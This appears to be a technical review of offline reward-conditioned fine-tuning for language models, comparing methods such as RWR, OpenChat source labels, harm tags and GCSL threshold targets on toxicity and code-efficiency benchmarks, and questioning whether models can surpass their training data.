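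They trained three offline versions from the same SFT model and the same scored answers. The first was trained only on answers with above-average rewards. The second used RWR with $\beta = 5$. The third, *conditional alignment*, put the reward as a number just before the answer. They also trained a version with PPO, which wrote its own answers to the prompts from this dataset. GPT-4 graded all the models' answers to 160 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The computing time is in hours on a single NVIDIA A100 graphics processor and includes preparing the data.

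| Training | Average GPT-4 grade | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| RWR | 5.62 | 64 |
| Reward in the prompt | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditioning matched PPO with 9 per cent of the computing time, although Hu and colleagues say they had not fully optimised their PPO system for speed. People who ranked the answers also placed conditioning level with PPO, and they placed RWR last.

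RWR made the model worse than it was before this stage. The weights again varied little. Most rewards lay between −2.5 and 2.5, and with $\beta = 5$ an answer at the top of that range counts only 2.7 times as much as one at the bottom. The comparisons include rejected answers as well as preferred ones, so the weighted model was probably imitating many poor answers that the SFT model had not been trained on. The conditioned model trained on the same answers, but it could associate the poor ones with low numbers. When asked how to improve time management, it listed practical steps if the prompt specified a reward of 5.0 and produced an unrelated request for Python code if the prompt specified −5.0.

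The grades may also reflect length. Asked whether job creation matters more than technological progress, the RWR model replied only "Technological progress", while the conditioned model wrote a paragraph. The human raters judged richness, clarity and friendliness and did not check whether answers were true. When asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, the conditioned model said 200 million and attributed the figure to a report. The PPO model said 70 billion a day, which is about 49 million a minute. GPT-4 gave the conditioned model 9 and the PPO model 7 without settling which number was right.

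All of these results used a requested reward of 5.0, twice the upper end of the range that held most of the training data. In a footnote, 5.0 is described only as "a better choice". Li and colleagues object on this basis that the method leaves unclear which reward to request. A reward of 5.0 is five standard deviations above the average, so the training set can have contained very few such answers, and the model had to extrapolate from lower rewards. That worked here, but a developer with a different reward model would have to generate and score answers at each setting to know whether to request 2, 5 or 10.

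### Conditioning and weighting at once

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) combined the two methods in *OpenChat*. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. No one had scored the individual answers, so the researchers treated the source as a rough measure of quality. During training, they named the source in the prompt and gave GPT-4's conversations a weight of 1 and GPT-3.5's a weight of 0.1. When using the trained model, they always named GPT-4 in the prompt.

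They derive this from the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty, but the penalty keeps the model close to the answers from each source instead of to the original model. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_c(y \mid x, c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_c}{\beta}\right)$$

where $c$ is the source, $\pi_c$ is the distribution of that source's answers and $r_c$ is the reward assigned to the source. Every answer from one source has the same reward, so the exponential cancels when the probabilities are made to add to 1, which leaves $\pi_c$. With unlimited data and capacity, the weights would have no effect. In practice, 6,000 conversations at weight 1 and 64,000 at weight 0.1 give the two sources nearly equal influence on the shared parameters.

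Wang and colleagues then removed each component in turn, which separates the two methods more clearly than any other experiment in these papers. The figures are average percentage win rates against older OpenAI models on three sets of prompts, judged mainly by GPT-4.

| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Source in the prompt, with weights | 77.3 |
| Source in the prompt, no weights | 74.0 |
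| Weights only | 60.5 |
| Neither | 52.7 |
| SFT on GPT-4's conversations only | 64.5 |
| SFT on GPT-3.5's conversations only | 42.8 |

Conditioning on the source added 21.3 points without weighting and 16.8 with it. Weighting added 7.8 points without conditioning and 3.3 with it. Conditioning contributed far more even though the weights were stronger this time, with one source counting ten times as much as the other. Weighting alone did worse than discarding GPT-3.5's conversations, which is equivalent to giving them zero weight.

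The full method's advantage over filtering varied between benchmarks. On Vicuna-bench, the model trained only on GPT-4's conversations won 84.4 per cent of the time and the full method won 85.0 per cent. On MT-bench, the figures were 33.4 and 57.5 per cent. GPT-4 may favour models trained to write like it, which would help both models.

A source label is cruder than graded feedback. GPT-4 rated 128 conversations from each source and scored its own higher overall, but quality varied within both groups. Wang and colleagues concede that judging quality by source may be too simple and suggest rewards that reflect the quality of each example.

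### Labels against filters since 2025

More recent work has mostly compared labels with filtering. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended the labelling of harmful text to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a special token, the *harm tag*, only into text that their classifiers rated unsafe. The tags appeared at random positions and made up 5 per cent of that text's length.

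Korbak and colleagues had put "good" in the prompt, but Maini and colleagues used the model as its own harm classifier during generation, in a procedure called Safe Beam Search. At each step, a program extends several candidate answers and checks how likely the model is to produce the harm tag next. It discards the half for which the tag is most likely and keeps the most likely text among the rest.

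The main measure was how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. Such fine-tuning tends to undo safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With unsafe text rewritten in an educational style | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals added | 25.1% |
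| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With harm tags as well | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, which Maini and colleagues attribute to the model never having seen unsafe text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a related effect from adding toxic text from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data. The model was more toxic before steering, but once researchers steered it away from toxic text, adding more 4chan data made it less toxic, up to a point.

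Maini and colleagues also tried adding harm tags only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, and about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded. They conclude, as Korbak and colleagues did, that labels work better when used from the start of training. But the 8 per cent figure seems to come from the full system, which also included rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Those had already lowered the rate to 20 per cent without tags, so the timing of the tags probably explains only part of the gap.

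A follow-up from the same group found more mixed results on timing. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data and methods fixed and introduced the interventions after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20 to 60 per cent often gave the most robust models. Starting at the beginning was better when safety information was used to steer the text during generation. Early labels therefore seem most useful to developers who plan to use them after training.

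For quality in general, *Introspective X Training* (2026) tests more cleanly whether to keep poor text. It put quality tokens on all the data, then restricted some training runs to the top one, two or three tiers. The filtered runs kept their tokens, so the only difference was whether the model also saw the lower tiers. Keeping all the data worked better when the aim was to raise performance rather than suppress a capability.

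Requesting any tier except "low" gave better results than using no token, but "medium-high", apparently not the top tier, worked best. If the highest label isn't always the best one to request, the objection to Hu and colleagues' method also applies to labels with only a few levels, and developers would still need to test each label.

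## What did the 2026 experiments on toxic text and code find?

The 2023 trials favoured conditioning, but they used mild weights or coarse labels, and none stated a minimum score in words. Li and colleagues tested targets that did, using fixed sets of scored answers, and compared them with filtered SFT, iw-SFT and several preference methods. Stating a minimum score in words gave the best overall scores of any offline method on both toxic text and code. The toxicity gain is small in absolute terms and was measured by a single automatic rater. The code gain is larger, but most of it comes from easy tasks, and Li and colleagues have revised the breakdown by difficulty once.

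### The model and the targets

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the same model that wrote the answers in the toxicity dataset. Li and colleagues trained it with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the trained model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

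where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Li and colleagues used $r = 13$, so a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns keeps its 4 million original entries and gains 52,000 trainable ones.

The researchers ran each experiment three times with different random seeds, averaged the results, and tested differences with a paired t-test at the 5 per cent level. With three pairs, a difference passes that test only if its average is more than about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the three differences. Varying the seeds shows how much the results depend on randomness in training and sampling, but not how much they would change with another set of training answers or test prompts.

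The paper describes four versions of the method. *GCSL* uses an interval target written as a special token, and *GCSL-NL* uses the same target in natural language. *GCSL-bey* (for "beyond") uses a threshold target written as a token, and *GCSL-bey-NL* uses the same threshold in natural language. At inference, the prompt always contains the highest target. For *GCSL-bey-NL*, this was a non-toxicity score above 0.85 for text, and a correct Python solution with an efficiency score above 0.92 for code.

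### Toxic text

The toxicity experiment resembles Quark without the repeated sampling. Li and colleagues trained on the untuned model's 85,000 scored answers to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and added Quark's KL penalty to the loss at the same strength. For the test, each trained model wrote five answers to each of 5,000 non-toxic prompts. They used *nucleus sampling*, which limits each choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

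The two measures are again average maximum toxicity and toxic probability. If the most toxic of five answers scores 0.62 for one prompt and 0.12 for another, the average maximum toxicity is 0.37. The toxic probability is 0.5 because one of the two prompts has an answer that scores above 0.5. Both measures depend only on the most toxic answer to each prompt, so they mainly test whether a model avoids occasional toxic answers.

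| Training | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic probability |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered SFT, best quarter of answers | 0.139 | 0.032 |
| GCSL (interval, token) | 0.134 | 0.027 |
| SFT-aug (repeated answers, no target) | 0.132 | 0.029 |
| LLMEraser | 0.131 | 0.028 |
| GCSL-NL (interval, words) | 0.129 | 0.027 |
| GCSL-bey (threshold, token) | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| GCSL-bey-NL (threshold, words) | 0.115 | 0.019 |

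LLMEraser, which makes a model unlearn unwanted characteristics, was the best existing method in the comparison. The new method, with a threshold target stated in words, beat it by 0.016 on average maximum toxicity, with reported variations of 0.005 for LLMEraser and 0.004 for the new method. The difference in toxic probability is less clear, at 0.009 with variations of 0.004 and 0.003.

Filtered SFT led to a toxic answer for about 160 of the 5,000 prompts, LLMEraser for about 140, and the threshold target in words for about 95. The threshold target therefore reduced the share of prompts with a toxic answer by about 40 per cent compared with filtered SFT, or 1.3 percentage points. Plain GCSL was only slightly better than filtered SFT, and its average maximum toxicity was higher than LLMEraser's, so conditioning on a score band alone helped little.

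These numbers look much lower than those in the Quark paper, where Quark reached 0.196 and 0.035, but Lu and colleagues took the worst of 25 answers instead of five and used a different language model. If every prompt were equally risky and the answers were independent, going from five answers to 25 would raise a toxic probability of 0.032 to about 0.15. Real risk is concentrated in certain prompts, so the increase would be smaller.

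The less toxic answers were not obviously less fluent. Perplexity under the untuned model was 58.27 for the threshold target in words and 57.69 for LLMEraser, a difference of 1 per cent.

### Which part of the target helped?

SFT-aug, a control that repeats good answers but leaves out the target, separates the effect of repetition from that of the target. Repeating answers lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.139 to 0.132. Adding the threshold as a token lowered it to 0.125, and replacing the token with words lowered it to 0.115. The target therefore accounted for 0.017 of the 0.024 total reduction.

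When Li and colleagues removed the explanation of the scale and kept only the short request for a score above 0.85, the results were 0.119 and 0.022, still better than with the token. They also repeated filtered SFT with cutoffs that kept between the top 60 and the top 10 per cent of answers. The threshold target in words did better than filtered SFT at every cutoff, on both toxicity and code.

It is harder to say whether thresholds are better than intervals. On toxicity, switching from intervals to thresholds improved results by 0.009 with tokens and 0.014 with words. However, the threshold versions also used goal filtering, which drops the targets below the median, while the interval versions trained on all five bands. Without goal filtering, average maximum toxicity was 0.173 for thresholds in tokens and 0.156 for thresholds in words. Both are worse than plain GCSL and filtered SFT.

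Thresholds helped with toxic text only after Li and colleagues removed the lower-scoring answers. Neither of the main results tables includes an interval model trained on just the top two bands, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the removal. Goal filtering mattered less on code, where thresholds expressed in words did better than every existing offline method even without it.

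### One rater for training and testing

Perspective API provided the training scores, the scale for the targets and the test results. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free classifier in 2017, and it became the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. They argue that using one tool both to prepare training data and to grade the resulting models rewards the tool's errors instead of exposing them. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of a harmless sentence, a model trained on its scores learns to avoid such sentences, which improves the model's test score even though the sentences were harmless.

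Some of these errors are well known. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Other researchers found that it labels replies to hate speech as hateful and misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. A model could therefore lower its toxicity score by mentioning certain groups less often, or by expressing the same contempt more politely. Human raters could detect this, and Lu and colleagues used them to test Quark. For this task, Li and colleagues used only the two Perspective scores and perplexity.

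The score is also hard to interpret. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions allowed annotators of the training data to label a comment toxic for rudeness alone. Jigsaw then normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike real collections of text. A score of 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that 15 per cent of readers would object, and the target "greater than 0.85" is meaningful only for this classifier.

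Perspective scores a text without its context, based on only the first 501 characters. If a chat model's answer were longer, the rest would affect neither the training score nor the test score.

Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. About 22,000 prompts had originally scored above 0.5 for toxicity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 per cent. Average scores fell by about 0.10, roughly four times the gap between filtered SFT and the threshold target in words.

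Such an update is less of a problem for comparisons within one study, provided that the same version of the classifier scored all the answers. But it can change rankings as well as averages. When researchers rescored the toxicity results for 37 models in HELM, a large benchmark of language models, their order changed.

### Code that is correct and fast

The code experiment has a more objective measure of quality because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Mercury is a benchmark of 1,889 Python tasks at three levels of difficulty, each with reference solutions of varying speed. Li and colleagues drew 20,000 task-solution pairs from its training portion, an average of more than ten solutions per task. The model can therefore train on fast and slow solutions to the same problem, unlike in the toxicity data, where each prompt has only one answer.

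To grade a program, a computer runs it in an isolated environment, checks its output and compares its speed with that of the reference solutions. For $N$ tasks, let $c_i$ be 1 if the program for task $i$ passes every test and 0 if it fails, and let $e_i$ be its efficiency, from 0 to 1. Then

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i, \qquad \text{Beyond Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, e_i$$

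A fast program that gives a wrong result adds nothing to either measure. The last column below is the Beyond Score divided by the pass rate, which gives the average efficiency of the programs that passed.

| Training | Pass rate | Beyond Score | Efficiency of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.675 | 0.498 | 0.74 |
| KTO | 0.685 | 0.512 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 0.698 | 0.534 | 0.77 |
| Filtered SFT | 0.723 | 0.563 | 0.78 |
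| AlphaDPO | 0.710 | 0.588 | 0.83 |
| iw-SFT | 0.734 | 0.602 | 0.82 |
| GCSL (interval, token) | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.91 |
| GCSL-NL (interval, words) | 0.731 | 0.662 | 0.91 |
| GCSL-bey (threshold, token) | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.88 |
| GCSL-bey-NL (threshold, words) | 0.777 | 0.714 | 0.92 |

SimPO and AlphaDPO are variants of DPO. SimPO removes the frozen reference model, and AlphaDPO adapts the training objective to compensate for the reference model being fixed. For DPO, Li and colleagues chose the five pairs of solutions per task whose running times differed most.

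Plain GCSL produced correct programs slightly less often than filtered SFT, and its pass rate was 0.016 below that of iw-SFT, which reweights the best solutions by their probability under the model. GCSL's higher Beyond Score comes entirely from the speed of the programs that passed. In theory, requesting the top band should give the same result as imitating the top fifth of solutions, and filtered SFT does nearly that by training on the top quarter. The difference suggests that the GCSL model learned something about speed from slower solutions that were labeled as slow.

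Threshold targets also improved correctness, although the training score ranked solutions by speed. For the version that states the target in words, the higher pass rate accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain in Beyond Score over filtered SFT. That version would have scored about 0.605 if its passing programs had been only as efficient as those from filtered SFT.

SFT-aug had a pass rate of 0.727 and a Beyond Score of 0.598, so repeating the faster solutions raised the Beyond Score by 0.035. The threshold token added another 0.078, and the wording added 0.038. About half of the improvement therefore came from a token that had no meaning before training. This is the paper's best evidence that the model learned to use the target, since neither repetition nor the ordinary meaning of the words can explain it.

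### Are the gains largest on hard tasks?

Li and colleagues write that the method's advantage is particularly large on difficult problems, though their results by difficulty only partly support this. They reason that solutions to hard problems vary more in quality, so the model can learn more from graded scores.

| Training | Easy: pass | Easy: Beyond | Medium: pass | Medium: Beyond | Hard: pass | Hard: Beyond |
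|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered SFT | 0.888 | 0.673 | 0.784 | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.452 |
| AlphaDPO | 0.884 | 0.671 | 0.694 | 0.545 | 0.528 | 0.523 |
| iw-SFT | 0.886 | 0.752 | 0.782 | 0.580 | 0.538 | 0.450 |
| GCSL | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.692 | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.448 |
| GCSL-NL | 0.920 | 0.918 | 0.700 | 0.543 | 0.542 | 0.452 |
| GCSL-bey | 0.959 | 0.920 | 0.780 | 0.612 | 0.540 | 0.446 |
| GCSL-bey-NL | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.828 | 0.614 | 0.584 | 0.545 |

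The threshold target in words raised the pass rate over filtered SFT by 0.036 on easy tasks, 0.044 on medium ones and 0.079 on hard ones, so the gain grew with difficulty, as the claim predicts. The gains over iw-SFT were 0.038, 0.046 and 0.046, so medium and hard tasks benefited equally.

The claim does not hold for the Beyond Score, the paper's primary measure. The gain over iw-SFT was 0.170 on easy tasks, 0.034 on medium ones and 0.095 on hard ones. The relative gain was also smaller on hard tasks than on easy ones, at 21 per cent compared with 23 per cent. AlphaDPO outperformed iw-SFT on hard tasks with a score of 0.523, which leaves the new method a lead of 0.022.

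The other three versions did no better than filtered SFT on the Beyond Score for hard tasks. Both interval versions also had lower pass rates on medium tasks, about 0.70 compared with 0.784. Plain GCSL's higher overall Beyond Score therefore comes entirely from easy problems. If the model learned subtle differences between solutions to hard problems from graded scores, as Li and colleagues suggest, plain GCSL should have helped on those problems too.

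### Figures that changed between versions

A failing program scores 0 and a passing one scores at most 1, so a Beyond Score can never exceed the corresponding pass rate. The first version of the paper contained some Beyond Scores that did. The revised version has a different breakdown by difficulty, without these impossible values, but nearly all the overall figures are unchanged. One apparent exception is the pass rate of GCSL-NL, which is 0.764 in a table in the first version and 0.731 in the revised main table.

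The overall figures are averages over the same tasks, so it is odd that the results for each difficulty level changed while the overall figures did not. A mistake in sorting the results by difficulty could explain this, because the overall figures don't depend on the sorting. If easy, medium and hard tasks make up about 41, 22 and 37 per cent of the test, the revised breakdown reproduces the overall pass rate and Beyond Score of all ten methods to within about 0.001. This makes a typing error in the revised table unlikely, but it doesn't confirm that the measurements are correct.

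The results for easy tasks still look surprising. For three of the four versions, the Beyond Score is only 0.001 or 0.002 below the pass rate, so almost every correct easy program must have had nearly the maximum efficiency. Correct programs from the same three versions averaged between 0.74 and 0.78 on medium tasks, and those from iw-SFT averaged 0.85 on easy tasks. Easy problems may often have one obvious fast solution that the trained models found every time. But these Beyond Scores are almost at their upper limit, the pass rate, which some figures in the first version exceeded. With the same mix of tasks, easy problems also account for about three fifths of the new method's overall lead over iw-SFT.

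By a rough calculation, if the correct easy programs had been only as efficient as those from iw-SFT, the overall Beyond Score of the threshold target in words would fall from 0.714 to about 0.66, still well above the 0.602 of iw-SFT. Plain GCSL would fall from 0.650 to just under 0.60 and lose its lead over iw-SFT. The main result on code is therefore fairly robust to an error in the efficiency figures for easy programs, but the case for interval targets depends on those figures being right.

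### A larger model and a third task

Li and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about twice as many parameters and comes from a different developer, Meta.

| Training | Pass rate | Beyond Score | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSL (interval, token) | 0.629 | 0.501 | 0.112 | 0.014 |
| GCSL-NL (interval, words) | 0.634 | 0.514 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
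| Filtered SFT | 0.635 | 0.515 | 0.114 | 0.013 |
| AlphaDPO | 0.651 | 0.523 | not tested | not tested |
| LLMEraser | not tested | not tested | 0.110 | 0.015 |
| GCSL-bey (threshold, token) | 0.662 | 0.553 | 0.107 | 0.012 |
| GCSL-bey-NL (threshold, words) | 0.694 | 0.610 | 0.104 | 0.010 |

The version with the threshold target stated in words again scored best on every measure. On code, it beat filtered SFT by 0.059 in pass rate and 0.095 in Beyond Score. On toxicity, there was little left to improve, and the difference in toxic probability between filtered SFT and the best version corresponds to about 15 of 5,000 prompts.

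Plain GCSL, which uses interval targets, beat filtered SFT on Beyond Score by 0.087 with Qwen but trailed it by 0.014 with Llama. The apparent benefit of learning from labeled slow solutions therefore depends on the model, or on whatever produced the very high scores on Qwen's easy tasks. The evidence for threshold targets is stronger because they led on both models, whether Li and colleagues wrote them as tokens or in words.

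In the third task, recommending CDs and vinyl records from Amazon customers' ratings, the threshold target in words also came first.

### The missing comparisons

The two main results tables and the Llama table all omit the untuned model, so the results rank the fine-tuning methods without showing how much any of them improved on the starting point. Fine-tuning can make a capable model worse, as ordinary SFT did with Wen and colleagues' small Qwen3 model. The high perplexity scores are also hard to interpret without a score for the untuned model's own answers.

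The training settings make this omission more important. Li and colleagues tried learning rates, which set the size of each update, between 0.0000001 and 0.00001. Developers commonly train LoRA adapters at around 0.0001, ten times the highest rate Li and colleagues tried. Training may therefore have changed the models only slightly, in which case much of their performance would come from Qwen itself.

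The tables also leave out results for the untuned model with the target sentence in its prompt. Qwen3-4B-Instruct can already follow instructions, so a request for efficient Python code might lead it to choose a faster algorithm without further training. A model trained with filtered SFT might respond to the sentence too. In the published comparison, only the models trained with targets in words were given the sentence at test time, so their advantage includes any effect it would have had without that training.

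Prompting alone could explain only part of the improvement. An untrained token cannot work as an instruction, yet the threshold token beat SFT-aug by 0.007 on average maximum toxicity and by 0.078 on Beyond Score. The further gains from wording, 0.010 and 0.038, might have come from prompting alone. One more run of the untuned model on each test set would test this without any training.

The main tables also lack a model whose weights rise with the score, as they do in reward-weighted regression. The weights in iw-SFT don't depend on the score, and SFT-aug comes closest because it counts the best answers twice. The experiments show that a stated target can beat filtering and mild repetition, but not whether it would beat well-tuned reward weights on the same data.

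No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments by October 2026. Li and colleagues have released their code and data, and anyone with a suitable graphics processor can run Mercury's tests. The toxicity results are harder to check. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will close permanently after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw accepted new access requests only until February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but a replication would have to score new answers from newly trained models. After December, researchers will need a different rater for that, and its scores will not be comparable with those in the table.

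## Can the model do better than its training data?

Li and colleagues designed threshold targets to solve a problem they call *bounded learning*, in which a model trained to imitate a set of answers ends up about as good as the average answer in the set. They argue that an interval target such as "between 0.8 and 0.9" only teaches the model to reproduce typical answers from that band, while "at least 0.8" pushes it toward better ones. Their appendix shows that the mathematics of maximum likelihood does not support this distinction, so their argument depends on how a trained model responds to new prompts. The experiments show that training on several targets changes those responses, but they do not show that the model surpasses its best training answers.

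### Why imitation tends towards the average

Take one target $g$, and let $q_g(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of the answers to prompt $x$ that have this target in the training set. As with ordinary SFT, the loss on these examples is a constant plus a KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_g(\theta) = C_g + \epsilon_g(\theta), \qquad \epsilon_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_g(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, g)\big)$$

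where $C_g$ is the constant and $\epsilon_g$ measures how far the model's answers are from the recorded ones, averaged over the prompts with that target. The score determines which answers receive the target, but it has no further role in the loss. If the model fits perfectly, $\epsilon_g$ is zero and its expected score on those prompts equals the average score of the recorded answers.

Li and colleagues extend this to a model that fits imperfectly. Let $\bar r_g$ be the average score of the recorded answers and $J_g(\theta)$ the expected score of the model's own answers to the same prompts. Then

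$$\big|J_g(\theta) - \bar r_g\big| \;\le\; (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_g(\theta)}{2}}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. The proof has three steps:

1. Turning one distribution into another means moving some amount of probability between answers. If that amount is 0.1, the expected score changes by at most 0.1 times the range of scores.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that amount to the square root of half the KL divergence.
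3. Jensen's inequality extends the limit from one prompt to the average over prompts, because an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

Suppose the top band contains two equally common answers to a prompt, with scores of 0.85 and 0.95, so $\bar r_g$ is 0.90. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, $\epsilon_g$ is about 0.020. With scores between 0 and 1, the bound allows a gap of about 0.10, so the expected score must lie between about 0.80 and 1. The actual value is 0.91. If the two probabilities were swapped, the loss would be the same, but the expected score would be 0.89. The loss therefore does not depend on whether an error raises or lowers quality.

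For real answers, the bound is usually too loose to limit the gap, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at its tokens. With 200 tokens and a divergence of only 0.01 at each, $\epsilon_g$ is 2 and the permitted gap is 1, the entire range of scores. The bound describes how a model behaves as its fit approaches perfection, and a model trained briefly on a limited dataset may be far from a perfect fit.

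### The top threshold has the same answers as the top interval

With five score bands, the answers that meet the highest threshold are exactly those in the fifth band, so a threshold target and an interval target at that level have the same $q_g$, average $\bar r_g$ and bound.

Band targets and threshold targets differ only below the highest target. If the fourth band averages 0.7 and the fifth 0.9, a model asked for the fourth band tends towards 0.7, while one asked for at least the fourth threshold tends towards 0.8. But users ask for the highest target, where both tend towards 0.9. Li and colleagues accept that their analysis applies to threshold targets, although one of their comparison tables lists the "bounded learning constraint" as applying to classic GCSL but not to threshold training.

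They reply that the bound covers only the training prompts. In the toxicity data, each training prompt has one recorded answer, so a model that fit the data perfectly would have memorised that answer. A new prompt has no recorded answer, so the model's response depends on what it learned in pretraining and on parameters that every training example has changed, including examples with lower targets. Li and colleagues expect a model trained on several thresholds to learn what separates good answers from better ones. They also expect that when targets are written in words, the model will use its existing understanding of terms such as "efficiency" and "greater than". As a precedent, they cite few-shot prompting, in which a model performs an unfamiliar task after reading a few examples.

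They are right that the bound does not limit how good outputs can be on new prompts, but it does not guarantee a minimum quality either. Few-shot prompting shows only that models can generalise from a few examples, not that they generalise towards higher quality than the examples have. Whether they do depends on the task and the model, so it has to be measured.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

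A model can also surpass its data without any quality target. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that a model that perfectly imitates an equal mixture of experts never outperforms the best expert, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. But it can outperform the best expert if its answers are generated at a low *temperature*, a setting that shifts probability towards the options that are already most likely under the model.

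Suppose several chess players each find the best move 60 per cent of the time and scatter their mistakes over many other moves. A perfect imitator also finds it 60 per cent of the time. A program that always picks the imitator's most probable move finds it every time, because the players choose the best move more often than any single mistake. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

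They tested the idea with 50-million-parameter transformers trained on games from the chess site Lichess, without the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300. With the temperature close to zero, both played at a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data.

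For the toxicity test, Li and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which removes the least likely tokens and so has a milder effect of the same kind. It could raise any of their models above the average of its training answers, including one trained by filtered SFT. This kind of effect would help less with the speed of code if the most common solution to a problem is slow, since a majority vote favours common answers whether or not they are good.

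### Did the models surpass their best answers?

The direct test is to compare a model's score with the average score of the top band, but Li and colleagues do not report that average. Without it, an advantage over filtered SFT shows only that one training method worked better than the other, and both models could still write worse answers than the ones they learned from.

For code, the best model scored below the average for the top band of its training data. Its Beyond Score was 0.714, and every solution in that band scores at least the highest threshold. Li and colleagues give this threshold as 0.92 in one description of their prompts and 0.82 in another.

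The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which had to solve new problems and failed 22 per cent of them. The training data contain essentially no failures, because Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, collected the solutions from past submissions to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and tested each one. The model's correct programs averaged 0.92 for efficiency. That makes them about as fast as the slowest solutions in the top band if the band's threshold was 0.92, but if it was 0.82, they may have been faster or slower than the band's average.

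Mercury also cannot show that a program is faster than every human solution. For a program that passes, the efficiency score is

$$e = \frac{t_{\max} - t}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}$$

where $t$ is its running time and $t_{\max}$ and $t_{\min}$ are the times of the slowest and fastest reference solutions. If the references take between 100 and 500 milliseconds, a program that takes 200 scores 0.75. One that takes 80 milliseconds scores 1, the same as one that takes 100, because the benchmark replaces any time below the fastest reference with that reference's time. A model can therefore beat the average of its best training solutions on this measure, but not the best of them.

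The toxicity results do not show whether the model can do better than its training data. A top threshold of 0.85 means that answers in the top band have toxicity scores below 0.15, so the band's average could be anywhere from 0 to 0.15. The best model's average maximum toxicity was 0.115, so its average answer was at most that toxic, which could be better or worse than the band's average. The prompts also differ, since the test used only non-toxic ones. If 0.85 marks the top fifth, about four fifths of the untuned model's training answers scored above 0.15 for toxicity, while the worst of five answers from filtered SFT averaged only 0.139 on the test prompts. A fair comparison would need the untuned model's answers to the test prompts and the average score of the best fifth of them.

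### What the control rules out

In GCSL-bey, the model is given the threshold as a token. It beat SFT-aug, the control that repeats the same answers without a target. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the gain comes from the target rather than repetition, but it does not show that the model exceeded the bound.

SFT-aug imitates the top two bands together, with the top band counted twice. If the bands have average quality scores of 0.7 and 0.9, the quality of its outputs tends towards 0.83. A model that has learned to distinguish the two thresholds tends towards 0.9 when asked for the higher one. GCSL-bey should therefore beat SFT-aug even if bounded learning limits it completely.

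Comparing GCSL-bey with plain GCSL is more informative, because the highest target covers the same answers in both. GCSL-bey did better on both toxicity and code, whereas the two models would have done equally well if only the average of those answers mattered. So the rest of the training set must have affected how the model responded to its highest target, as Li and colleagues argue.

It is less clear that the model learned a progression from good to better. Goal filtering leaves only two thresholds, so the model has only one step to learn from. When the researchers kept all five thresholds, GCSL-bey did worse than plain GCSL on both tasks. If the model were learning to move from one quality level to the next, more levels should have helped, unless the harm from the extra low-quality examples outweighed the benefit of the extra steps.

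Another experiment with GCSL-bey-NL, the version that states the threshold in words, supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues varied how many of the lower thresholds they removed, in one case removing every threshold below the 75th percentile. With the default five bands, that would leave only one, so every training prompt would contain the same sentence and the model would have no second target to compare with the first. The model still did better than LLMEraser on toxicity and iw-SFT on code, the strongest existing offline method in each comparison.

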